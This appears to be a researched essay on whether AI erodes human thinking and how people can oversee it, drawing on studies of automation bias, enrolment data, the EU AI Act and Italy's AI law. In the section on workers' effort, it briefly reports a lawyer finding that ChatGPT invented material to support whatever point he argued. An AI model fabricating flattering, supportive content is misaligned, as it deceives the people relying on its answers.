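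Trusting an AI and thinking less about its answers can be careless, as when an accountant signs a spreadsheet without reading it, but it can also be sensible. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email has good reason to trust it and think about something else. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the AI's answers were right, so their survey cannot distinguish sensible trust from carelessness.

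People also gave reasons other than choice for thinking less. A sales representative with a daily quota set by their employer said there was little time to think about the results, and 44 of the 319 participants mentioned a lack of time. Another 58 had trouble judging the AI's answers, often because they did not know the subject well enough. People who cannot judge a translation, for example, lack the ability rather than choosing not to use it. The 55 who thought the task too trivial to deserve much thought come closer to the retreat Mattarella warned of, though many of them were probably right about the task.

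Workers shifted some of their effort from gathering information to checking it. One lawyer found that ChatGPT tended to invent material that supported whatever point he was making, and that checking it took valuable time. People said AI reduced the effort of understanding and organising ideas in 79% of the relevant examples, but the effort of evaluating them in only 55%. In about one in six, they said evaluation took more effort than before. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) argues that the danger is for people who delegate before forming their own view. A manager who decides what she thinks of a proposal before asking AI for objections is probably thinking more than she would have alone.

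The survey has no figures for how often the same people thought critically before they had AI, so the 59% cannot show a decline. Office workers did some tasks uncritically before chatbots existed, such as copying last year's report without reading it. The link with confidence also doesn't show that trusting AI causes people to think less, since an easy task could lead people both to trust AI more and to think less.

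Self-reports are also a poor guide to thinking. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort overall with less critical thinking, especially when they liked the AI's answer. The researchers had explained critical thinking with examples beforehand, which may have encouraged people to say they had done it. They also excluded 14 people for careless answers, which is a normal precaution but may remove some of the least diligent people from a study of effort. About 72% of the participants were under 35. However, six of the seven researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to offices and has little to gain from this result.

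### Accepting wrong answers

Experiments can show what people do when AI is wrong, without relying on their memories. Early in 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School published three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if three printers print three posters in three minutes, how long do 100 printers need to print 100 posters? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is three, because each printer takes three minutes to print one poster.

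Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. The lower score shows that some people who would have solved the puzzle alone evidently accepted a wrong answer, so they had the ability and did not use it.

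*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people are also less willing to admit that they do not know something when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Admitting ignorance often leads people to look something up, so losing the habit could do harm well beyond one wrong answer. But if rewarding accuracy does not solve the problem, laziness does not fully explain it. Some people probably believe the advice, and someone persuaded by a fluent wrong answer has not chosen to think less.

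Some people are more prone to this than others. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people discussed questions, many of them about everyday physics, with an AI assistant. Of the traits measured in the first three, a low "need for cognition", or little enjoyment of effortful thinking, had the clearest link with being persuaded. For the full susceptibility-to-persuasion scale, the link was similar in size in all three experiments but statistically reliable only in the third and in the pooled results. Lee and colleagues also found that people who generally reflect on their work were more likely to think critically about what AI gave them.

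Both findings are about tendencies people probably had before they used AI. They fit Leo XIV's view that avoiding thought is an old failing that AI makes easier to indulge, but they don't show that AI has made anyone lazier.

The experiments also make trusting AI look more foolish than it usually is. Researchers have to plant many errors to study how people respond to them, while current AI systems rarely fail at short puzzles. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100, checking every answer may waste more time than the one error would. That reasoning fails when the error is in a drug dose, or when the task is harder than the user realises. *Who Thinks First?* mentions an experiment in which knowledge workers with AI were more likely to get a task wrong when it was beyond the system's abilities.

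### Giving up sooner

The fraction experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* was the first of three with the same basic design, which had 1,222 participants in total. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalized for wrong guesses, so the share of problems they skipped is a fairly direct measure of unwillingness to try, although people also skip problems they find too hard.

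The table gives results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Experiment | People counted | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. As a result, 185 of the 191 people with AI stayed in the analysis, compared with 120 of the 163 without it.

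In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked solutions, then removed it, so that both groups lost something. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment again found a clear difference in skipping, but it was the smallest of the three.

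How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later skipped 13% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%, slightly less than people who had never had AI. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well at the start, so ability is less likely to explain the difference. But they chose how to use the assistant, and boredom with fractions could have led people both to ask for answers and to skip problems.

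The researchers suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that after a dozen instant answers, two minutes with a pencil feels slow. If so, each use of AI would make the next one more tempting. But the experiments lasted only about 15 minutes, and the tests came immediately afterwards. The effect might disappear within hours, or it might build up over months of daily use. The participants also received a flat payment, so they lacked the reason to persist that a student with an exam next week has.

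### Fewer students of computing

The figures that look most like a retreat from study come from the United States, where enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports declines of 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) reports that over two years enrolment in the subject fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students.

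Enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year colleges, and total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. A student who chooses nursing over programming still has to learn anatomy and pharmacology, so that choice isn't a retreat of intelligence.

Nova Learning's *Student Interest Is Shifting From Computer Science & AI Toward Engineering* (2026) describes a similar move among school students. The share whose main interest was computer science or AI fell from 42.3% in 2025 to 27.9% in 2026, while engineering almost doubled to 23%. This is weak evidence, because the company surveyed only students in its own network and a different number each year. Even if the shift is real, it would not suggest that students are avoiding hard subjects, since engineering is also demanding.

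Students have good reasons to be wary of computing as a career. If firms hire fewer junior programmers because AI writes the code, students may be avoiding the subject after careful thought. In that case AI would have caused the fall in enrolment without making anyone less willing to work hard.

Computing had also grown unusually fast. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), the University of Tennessee had 291 undergraduates in the subject in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 17% lower than the year before, but still almost twice the 2015 figure. At Carleton College in Minnesota, where students must choose a main subject by the end of their second year, MarketWatch found 73 computer science students in the final year and only 34 in the year below. High salaries probably attracted some of the students who joined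 during the boom more than the subject did, and those students would be the first to go elsewhere.

The number of computer science bachelor's degrees awarded at Stanford fell by 70, or almost 14%, in 2026 (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most of the 2026 graduates would have chosen their subject by 2024, when AI was much worse at programming than it is now. Fear of AI may have influenced their choice even then, but it is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

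Money matters too, especially for graduate students. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) cites the cost of study and limits on federal graduate loans alongside uncertainty about AI. Master's enrolment fell by 3.7% across all subjects, so part of the fall in computing may have little to do with the subject itself. Students in Italy do not depend on US federal loans, which is one reason not to apply these figures there.

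Enrolment figures can show students leaving education or moving to easier courses, but they miss the most likely form of withdrawal, in which a student enrols as usual and has a chatbot write every assignment. Records of how long students spend on exercises are better evidence of this, and the ten years of data from an adaptive tutor showed students spending less time on problems that AI could do for them.

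### Mathematicians who are losing heart

Mathematicians are a harder case, because few people go into research mathematics for the money. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Almost 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, when AI was solving one well-known problem after another. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), a commentary on the survey, reports that only 9% had become more likely to stay, and that 77% felt less motivated to do research while 10% felt more motivated.

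The respondents selected themselves. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked colleagues elsewhere to forward an online form, which spread through group chats and word of mouth. Nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't respond, and those who were upset about AI had more reason to reply. If only 40% of mathematicians had become less likely to stay, that group would have had to respond at three and a half times the rate of the rest to produce this result. That is possible, so the survey shows that the worry is common but not how common it is. Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating it as rigorous data collection.

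The 70% figure also combines small doubts with large ones. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as someone who had decided to quit. Those who do leave may think just as hard elsewhere, and one respondent was considering a move into AI safety.

The written comments contain more evidence about effort. One mathematician sometimes asks AI to explain an argument step by step instead of struggling with the paper, and finds it harder to struggle the next time. This is a first-hand account of reduced effort leading to lost skill, though it comes from one anonymous person. Another wrote that AI's suggestions kept them from getting stuck, but that they had missed some obvious ideas because the AI had not listed them. A third now spends less time on details and more on how the pieces of a project fit together, which is a different kind of thinking and perhaps an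 improvement.

Several respondents described pressure to use AI more than they wanted to. One doctoral student avoids it to develop properly, but sees students who use it publish more. Another has an adviser who expects heavy use, which leaves less time to learn things slowly. A third respondent would gladly use less AI if the whole field agreed on rules. People in this position are making less effort partly because their profession rewards quick results. A student who followed Leo's advice to exercise self-discipline would publish less and might miss out on a job.

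It can also be sensible to abandon a problem. Someone considering spending two months on a conjecture has to ask whether the work is worthwhile if AI could settle it tomorrow. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians should care less about being first to a result and more about deep understanding, judgment and communication. They want universities to consider talks, discussion and collaboration as well as papers when hiring. This would give young mathematicians a reason to keep thinking about questions that a machine has already answered. It may not satisfy those who entered the field to solve problems, and one respondent to the survey doubted that a job spent digesting proofs would be pleasant.

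### Old ciphers and new codebreakers

AI can also lead people to take on work that they would never have tried alone. In 2026 Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, had sat unread in an online archive. The AI broke the cipher in six hours, according to *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. The letter was about the positions of French and allied troops. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of his list since mid-September.

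Church spent several evenings on a letter that historians had left alone because they had more important things to do, and he was delighted with the result. He did not withdraw any effort. If many people use AI this way, they will think about more things than before, even if they think less about each one.

But almost all the codebreaking ability came from the AI. Church said he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He picked a promising letter, set the AI to work on it and had the result checked. He said that AI mostly brings persistence, which people in the fraction experiments showed less of after using AI. This case is therefore good evidence that AI extends what people can get done, but not that it makes them more able, since Church would probably need the AI just as much for the next cipher.

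Ciphers also suit newcomers unusually well, because they can partly check a solution by reading it. If two dozen lines of symbols turn into coherent French about troops who were really there, the key is almost certainly right. A newcomer who asks AI for a legal opinion has no such check. Even so, Church took his solution to Tomokiyo, who had learned about ciphers before AI could solve them. Tomokiyo has mixed feelings about how easily AI solved the old problems, and another codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." If such people give up the hobby, future newcomers will have fewer experts to consult.

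The transcription of Notre-Dame's medieval archives in Paris is a better example of AI extending an ability people already have. Julie Claustre, a historian, leads a project that trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of abbreviated Latin, which would have taken several decades by hand. The transcriptions have revealed details of the cathedral's building work, its staff and its care for abandoned children, and Claustre says they allow inquiries that were not possible before. The system recognises 88% to 94% of the characters correctly, so her team still needs people who can read the notaries' Latin and spot wrong words.

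## Does governing AI demand more human ability?

Governing AI demands more ability mainly from the professionals and officials who oversee it. They have to know both their subject and the system's weaknesses, even as the system takes over much of the work that gave them practice. Ordinary users often need less ability than before to get a good answer, and states need more experts without needing the whole population to become more expert. In some fields AI now outperforms the experts, so more training alone will not keep people in control there. They also need tools for checking results, outside testing and legal limits.

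### Three jobs called governing

Mattarella's verb, *governare*, covers several different jobs. A patient who asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together has to decide whether to believe the answer. A hospital pharmacist oversees a program that screens every prescription for dangerous combinations, and has to step in when it goes wrong. A health ministry decides what tests such a program must pass before any hospital may buy it.

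Mattarella asked for "greater" ability without saying greater than what. The fairest comparison is with the same job before AI. By that standard, the patient's job has become easier, since she once had to find and understand a leaflet. The pharmacist still has to know about medicines, and now also what kinds of mistakes the program makes. The ministry needs people who can test software as well as people who can test drugs.

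### Bainbridge's ironies

The best argument for Mattarella's claim is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered what happens to people who run an industrial plant or fly an aircraft once computers do most of the controlling.

1. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". The operator mostly watches for faults and takes over when one occurs.
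2. Operators who only watch lose the touch they had when they ran the plant by hand. They also forget how it behaves, because people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often.
3. They have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. They therefore need more skill than usual at a time when they have less.
4. People are bad at watching. Even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
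5. The owners installed the computer because it makes some decisions better and faster than people do. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running them by hand, and she reported a worry that their successors would never have the chance to learn those skills.

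Bainbridge based her paper on other people's studies rather than her own experiments. But the accountants' and pilots' loss of skill fits her argument well. Three decades later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Her argument fits some uses of AI better than others. She noted that operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and that someone who has to act suddenly has no time for this. A programmer whose AI agent gets stuck halfway through a large job has a similar problem, because he has to understand a lot of code he did not write before he can repair it. The argument applies less to an editor with an AI-written article, who can spend all afternoon on it.

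Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She wrote that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. A company that bought AI to save time will be reluctant to slow it down.

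### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments showed it by accepting a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved alone. Overseers may need to be more sceptical, but they can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI usually did better than people without it. But on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small gap of 0.23 standard deviations.

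That average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered the result by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combining the two also lowered results when people had to choose between fixed options, and seemed to raise them slightly when people had to create something, though that gain could have been chance.

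One of the experiments gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks, and two of these illustrate the pattern.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and it supports Mattarella, since the people who knew more about birds than the AI benefited most from using it. The hotel reviews support him less. People would have scored 73% if they had accepted every AI verdict, but they lost four points by overruling the AI at the wrong times. A warning about automation bias might have made them do even worse.

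Most of those experiments used older AI that classifies or predicts. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a new analysis that combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those working alone. But only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone, and in these, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. The gap is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so teamwork between people and AI has not necessarily got worse.

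Combinations of people and AI did better when each took a different part of the job. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense, because in more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. A person in that position redoes a job the AI has already done, and can add little if the AI is better at it.

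The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly harsh, because the one that did better in an experiment may have been partly lucky, and an employer does not always know in advance which to choose. The experiments also measured ordinary performance, such as accuracy or speed. An overseer who slightly lowers a system's average score might still be worth having if she prevents one disaster a year, but few experiments last long enough to detect such a benefit.

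### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

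Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the system's maker must enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard it and stop the system, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Human Oversight*. Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, according to another guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

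Mattarella asked for ability, preparation and intellectual strength. The Act shares the first two requirements, but its third is authority, which comes from an employer rather than from the person. A clerk may see that a program has misjudged an applicant and still have no power to change the decision, and more education would not give her that power.

Article 14 does not set a minimum level of performance for the overseer. The people judging hotel reviews could have understood the system's limits, known about automation bias and had full power to reject its verdicts, and still made the results worse. The article also mentions the danger of relying on a system too much, but not of relying on it too little. A good training course would cover both, and the duty to understand a system's capacities as well as its limits is a reason to do so.

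The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text published by the data protection firm DATUREX. But this requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The law may therefore allow a lighter check in border control, the setting of Leo XIV's October example of a person whose name ends up in a database.

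None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses the Act lists by purpose and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some guides still give the old date of August 2026. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

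### When the machine corrects the experts

More ability helps an overseer only if she can notice something the machine misses. In some parts of theoretical physics, this is becoming difficult even for leading specialists.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A world expert in the right field would typically need up to a day for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without hints, solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than three dollars each. At first the researchers thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, the researchers saw that the model's answers were right.

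One of those specialists, given a veto over the model, could have replaced a correct answer with his own wrong one. Further training would have made little difference, since these people were already among the best in their fields. This is more troubling for Mattarella's claim than the hotel reviews, where the overseers had no special knowledge.

Still, the specialists' knowledge was useful, because it let them find their own mistakes once the disagreement showed them where to look. Someone who knew no physics and had only the answer key would simply have marked the model wrong. An overseer can learn from a machine that is better than she is if she investigates disagreements without assuming that either side is right.

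The weaker systems made cruder errors. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 solved 21. In a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, both used formulas from an earlier paper that hold only in five dimensions. An expert could catch this error quickly, so expertise is worth more to a laboratory when it uses a cheap model than when it uses the best one.

Experts make mistakes on other problems too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had experts re-grade answers to leading physics tests and found faulty evaluations, with the best models close to full marks. *PHYRD* (2026) is less favourable to AI. Models asked to reproduce and extend published research often completed individual calculations without meeting every requirement of the problem. Some failed because they applied a calculation where the theory behind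 it did not hold.

Chandra and colleagues chose problems with definite answers that known techniques could reach. They think physicists still have to decide which questions are worth asking and change direction when one proves too hard, because current AI agents are poor at both. They base this on their own experience and make no prediction about future systems. If they are right, the physicist's most valuable ability is choosing what to work on, and checking the calculation matters less.

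### Easier to check than to find

A person doesn't always have to match a machine to check its work. Anyone who can count to nine can check a finished sudoku, though solving it might take them an hour.

Mathematicians can now do something similar with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against a few basic rules. They need to check that the statement at the top is the one they meant to prove, but Lean can check everything below it. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, its AI model Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in about eleven days. A reader who trusts Lean can rely on the result without following any of the argument.

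Checking also took less time than discovery when OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They found the answer in about 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and verifying it took another 17, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AI did both jobs, so this doesn't show that people were able to do the checking.

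An example from October 2026 involved people more closely. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length. Researchers had failed for decades to do much better, and many computer scientists assumed that nobody could. Claude found a method that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Even for a billion numbers, that change alone saves less than 2% of the steps, but the method refuted an assumption on which researchers had based many other results.

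In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe how they then worked to understand the method, simplified and strengthened it, and used it to solve other problems faster. They had tried similar approaches without success. Claude also checked the main results in Lean. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), appeared within the month.

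Lean could establish that the theorem was true without Alman or Vassilevska Williams. Their ability mattered for explaining why the method works and what else follows from it. This work is demanding, but it is closer to using AI well than to governing it.

A proof checker also checks only the statements it is given. For part of a later paper, *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), Lean has confirmed that the algorithms give correct answers but not how long they take, although speed is the reason to use them. Someone who knows the subject has to notice that Lean has not confirmed the speed.

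Outside mathematics and some programming, few decisions can be stated in a form that a computer could check in this way. No program can prove that a tribunal was right to disbelieve an asylum seeker, or that a school was right to expel a pupil. People can check whether the reasons are relevant and the facts correct, but even then they will sometimes disagree about the outcome.

### Governing someone more able than oneself

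People already govern experts who know more than they do. Patients choose surgeons, and ministers give orders to generals. They look at track records, ask for second opinions, require licences and hold someone liable when things go wrong. Similar arrangements can reduce how much ability each user or overseer of AI needs, though each of these arrangements has a weakness.

A second AI system can provide a second opinion cheaply. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and read the studies for their 2026 analysis, then had an agent built on a different family of models audit a sample. They warn that different models may still make similar errors, and their own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. Surgeons who trained at the same hospital can share bad habits too, but patients can look for one who trained elsewhere. The independence of two AI systems is harder to judge when their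 makers have trained them on much of the same text.

Independent evaluators can test a system once for everyone who will use it. They need great ability, and the faulty answer keys in physics show that even the best make mistakes, so they should publish enough of their tests for others to find errors. Their results will also be less useful to people who use the system for something the evaluators didn't test.

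Institutions can spread the work and give people a way to object. An applicant who appeals often knows facts about her case that neither the program nor the official had. She needs no knowledge of AI to point out that the income on her file belongs to someone else. But an appeal catches a mistake only after it has hurt someone, and only if that person knows a decision was made.

Legal limits require the least ability from users, because nobody has to supervise a system that the law forbids. Bainbridge similarly wrote that engineers should not build an industrial plant that can fail within seconds if they cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. But limits also prevent whatever good the system would have done, and governments need expert advice to decide where to set them.

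Some of these arrangements will need agreement between countries. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

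Both are calls for an agreement that does not yet exist. Burnham's principle also needs interpretation. If human control means that a person must approve every answer, the physics problems suggest requiring approval will sometimes make the answers worse. If it means that people decide what AI is for, where it may operate and when to stop it, they can keep control without being better at the work than the machine.

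### Whose ability has to grow

Mattarella's claim best fits oversight by professionals and officials. The pharmacist has to know medicines well enough to question the program, know the program well enough to tell which cases to doubt, and keep practising a job that the program now mostly does for her. Before AI, she needed only the knowledge of medicines, and her daily work maintained it.

The claim is much weaker for the patient with a question about two medicines. She may only need the sense to ask a pharmacist when the answer is important, and that was already good advice before chatbots existed.

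A government that writes rules for AI needs more technical knowledge than it used to, but it can hire people who have it. Mattarella complained in September that governments lack power over private technology companies. That may be the bigger problem, and clever officials cannot solve it by themselves.

Even for the pharmacist, the claim may eventually need changing. If the program becomes better than she is at judging every prescription, her own verdicts will add little, and she will do more good by testing it on difficult cases and investigating when it disagrees with her colleagues. That still requires a thorough knowledge of medicines, but she will have fewer chances to gain it on the job. Physics already faces this difficulty. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers. They now advise against assigning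 such problems to beginners unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through them, since a machine can supply the answer for a few dollars.

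## Is Italy building the abilities that Mattarella calls for?

Italy has put much of what Mattarella asked for into law, but it had barely begun to implement it when he spoke. A decree on AI training took effect on 23 October 2026, less than five weeks before his speech, and the government drafted it assuming it would need no extra state funding. Italian adults also have weaker reading, numeracy and problem-solving skills than adults in most rich countries.

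### What Italian adults can do

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 and scores them from 0 to 500. The latest round, in 2022 and 2023, covered 31 countries. The scores below come from the OECD's note on Italy, Il Sole 24 Ore and INAPP, the public institute that ran the survey in Italy.

| Skill | Italy, all adults | OECD average, all adults | Italy, ages 16 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
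| Literacy | 245 | 260 | 263 |
| Numeracy | 244 | 263 | 259 |
| Adaptive problem solving | 231 | 251 | 245 |

Adaptive problem solving means reaching a goal when conditions change, such as replanning a journey after a train is cancelled. Young Italians do better than Italian adults as a whole but score below the OECD average for their age in all three skills.

The OECD's *Insights and Interpretations* (2024) divides the scale into 50-point levels. Level 1 runs from 176 to 225, Level 2 from 226 to 275 and Level 3 from 276 to 325. Italy's average and the OECD's are both in Level 2, and the 15-point gap between them in literacy is less than a third of a level.

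The share of adults with low scores matters more. In literacy, 35% of Italian adults are at Level 1 or below, against an OECD average of 26%. People at Level 1 can find a clearly marked fact in a short text. At Level 3, they can work through a long, dense text and ignore material that looks relevant but isn't. Someone at Level 1 could probably read a chatbot's three-line answer about a tenancy, but would struggle to check it against a ten-page lease.

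Most of the survey took place before chatbots were widely used, so AI can't explain Italy's low scores. The survey did not test whether people can supervise an AI system, but checking an AI's answer usually involves reading, and often some arithmetic, so a course on AI will do little for people who lack these skills. Natale Forlani, the president of INAPP, said the lowest skills are concentrated in the country's less attractive areas, and he wanted investment to focus on the South.

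Italy also has few graduates. About 22% of Italians aged 25 to 64 have a degree or similar qualification, roughly half the OECD average. Among those aged 25 to 34, the share is about 32%, compared with 48% across the OECD.

Italians use AI less than other Europeans. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of Italians aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 33% across the EU. Italian firms are closer to the EU average. Istat, the national statistical institute, found that 16.4% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, double the share a year earlier, compared with 20% across the EU. Nearly 60% of the firms that had considered AI but not adopted it cited a lack of skills.

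These figures suggest that fewer Italians have had the chance to become dependent on AI. If so, Italy has a little more time to prepare than countries where people adopted it earlier, though probably not much, because adoption among firms has doubled.

### What Law 132 reserves for people

Italy's main AI law is Law 132 of 23 September 2025, which Mattarella signed. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes it as 28 articles that complement the EU's AI Act without adding obligations to it. This is not quite accurate, because the law requires professionals to tell their clients when they use AI, and the EU Act has no such general duty.

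The law's guiding idea is that AI should be "anthropocentric", or human-centred. The text, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), applies this idea to several groups.

- Judges must make every decision on the meaning of the law, the facts and evidence, and the ruling itself.
- Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must predominate.
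- Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent for themselves to the use of their data if the information they receive is clear.

These rules keep a person involved in decisions, but they don't build the ability to make them. The rule for professionals goes further by requiring intellectual work, but it is hard to apply. If a tax adviser spends ten minutes correcting an opinion that an AI system wrote in one minute, it isn't obvious whose work predominates. Parental consent doesn't affect how a child uses AI, and a 13-year-old with permission can copy her homework from a chatbot as easily as a 15-year-old without it.

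The rules still help somewhat to preserve human ability. A judge who must answer for the reasoning behind a decision has a motive to keep her skills up, and a clerk operating an AI system can't simply take her place. But the law relies on training for the rest, and it left most of that training to later decrees.

### The decree of October 2026

The first of those decrees is Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* lists 23 October as its effective date and training, employment and trade secrets among the areas it covers. The cabinet gave final approval to this decree and a second one on 4 August, according to the technology company noze's *Italian AI Act decrees*. The second mostly concerns policing and criminal law, so it has little bearing on people's abilities.

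The government detailed its training plans in the draft it sent to Parliament in July, which the Senato della Repubblica published as *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The final wording may differ because the government revised the decrees after receiving opinions on them. The draft included these plans:

| Group | What they should learn | Next step |
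|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Responsible use of generative AI, judging digital information, planning lessons | The education minister sets the rules for courses |
| Pupils | How AI systems work, what they can't do, how to examine their output critically | The same ministerial decree |
| University students | Technical, legal and ethical aspects relevant to their subject | Universities adapt their courses |
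| Regulated professions | Technical and legal matters and professional ethics, for a minimum number of hours | National councils change their training rules within six months |
| Health workers | AI training as a fixed share of their compulsory courses | A national commission sets the share |
| Court staff | Technical and legal matters, and oversight where a system is high-risk | The ministry and the school for judges arrange courses |
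| Other adults | Practical use of AI, taught through real tasks | Adult education centres set up courses |

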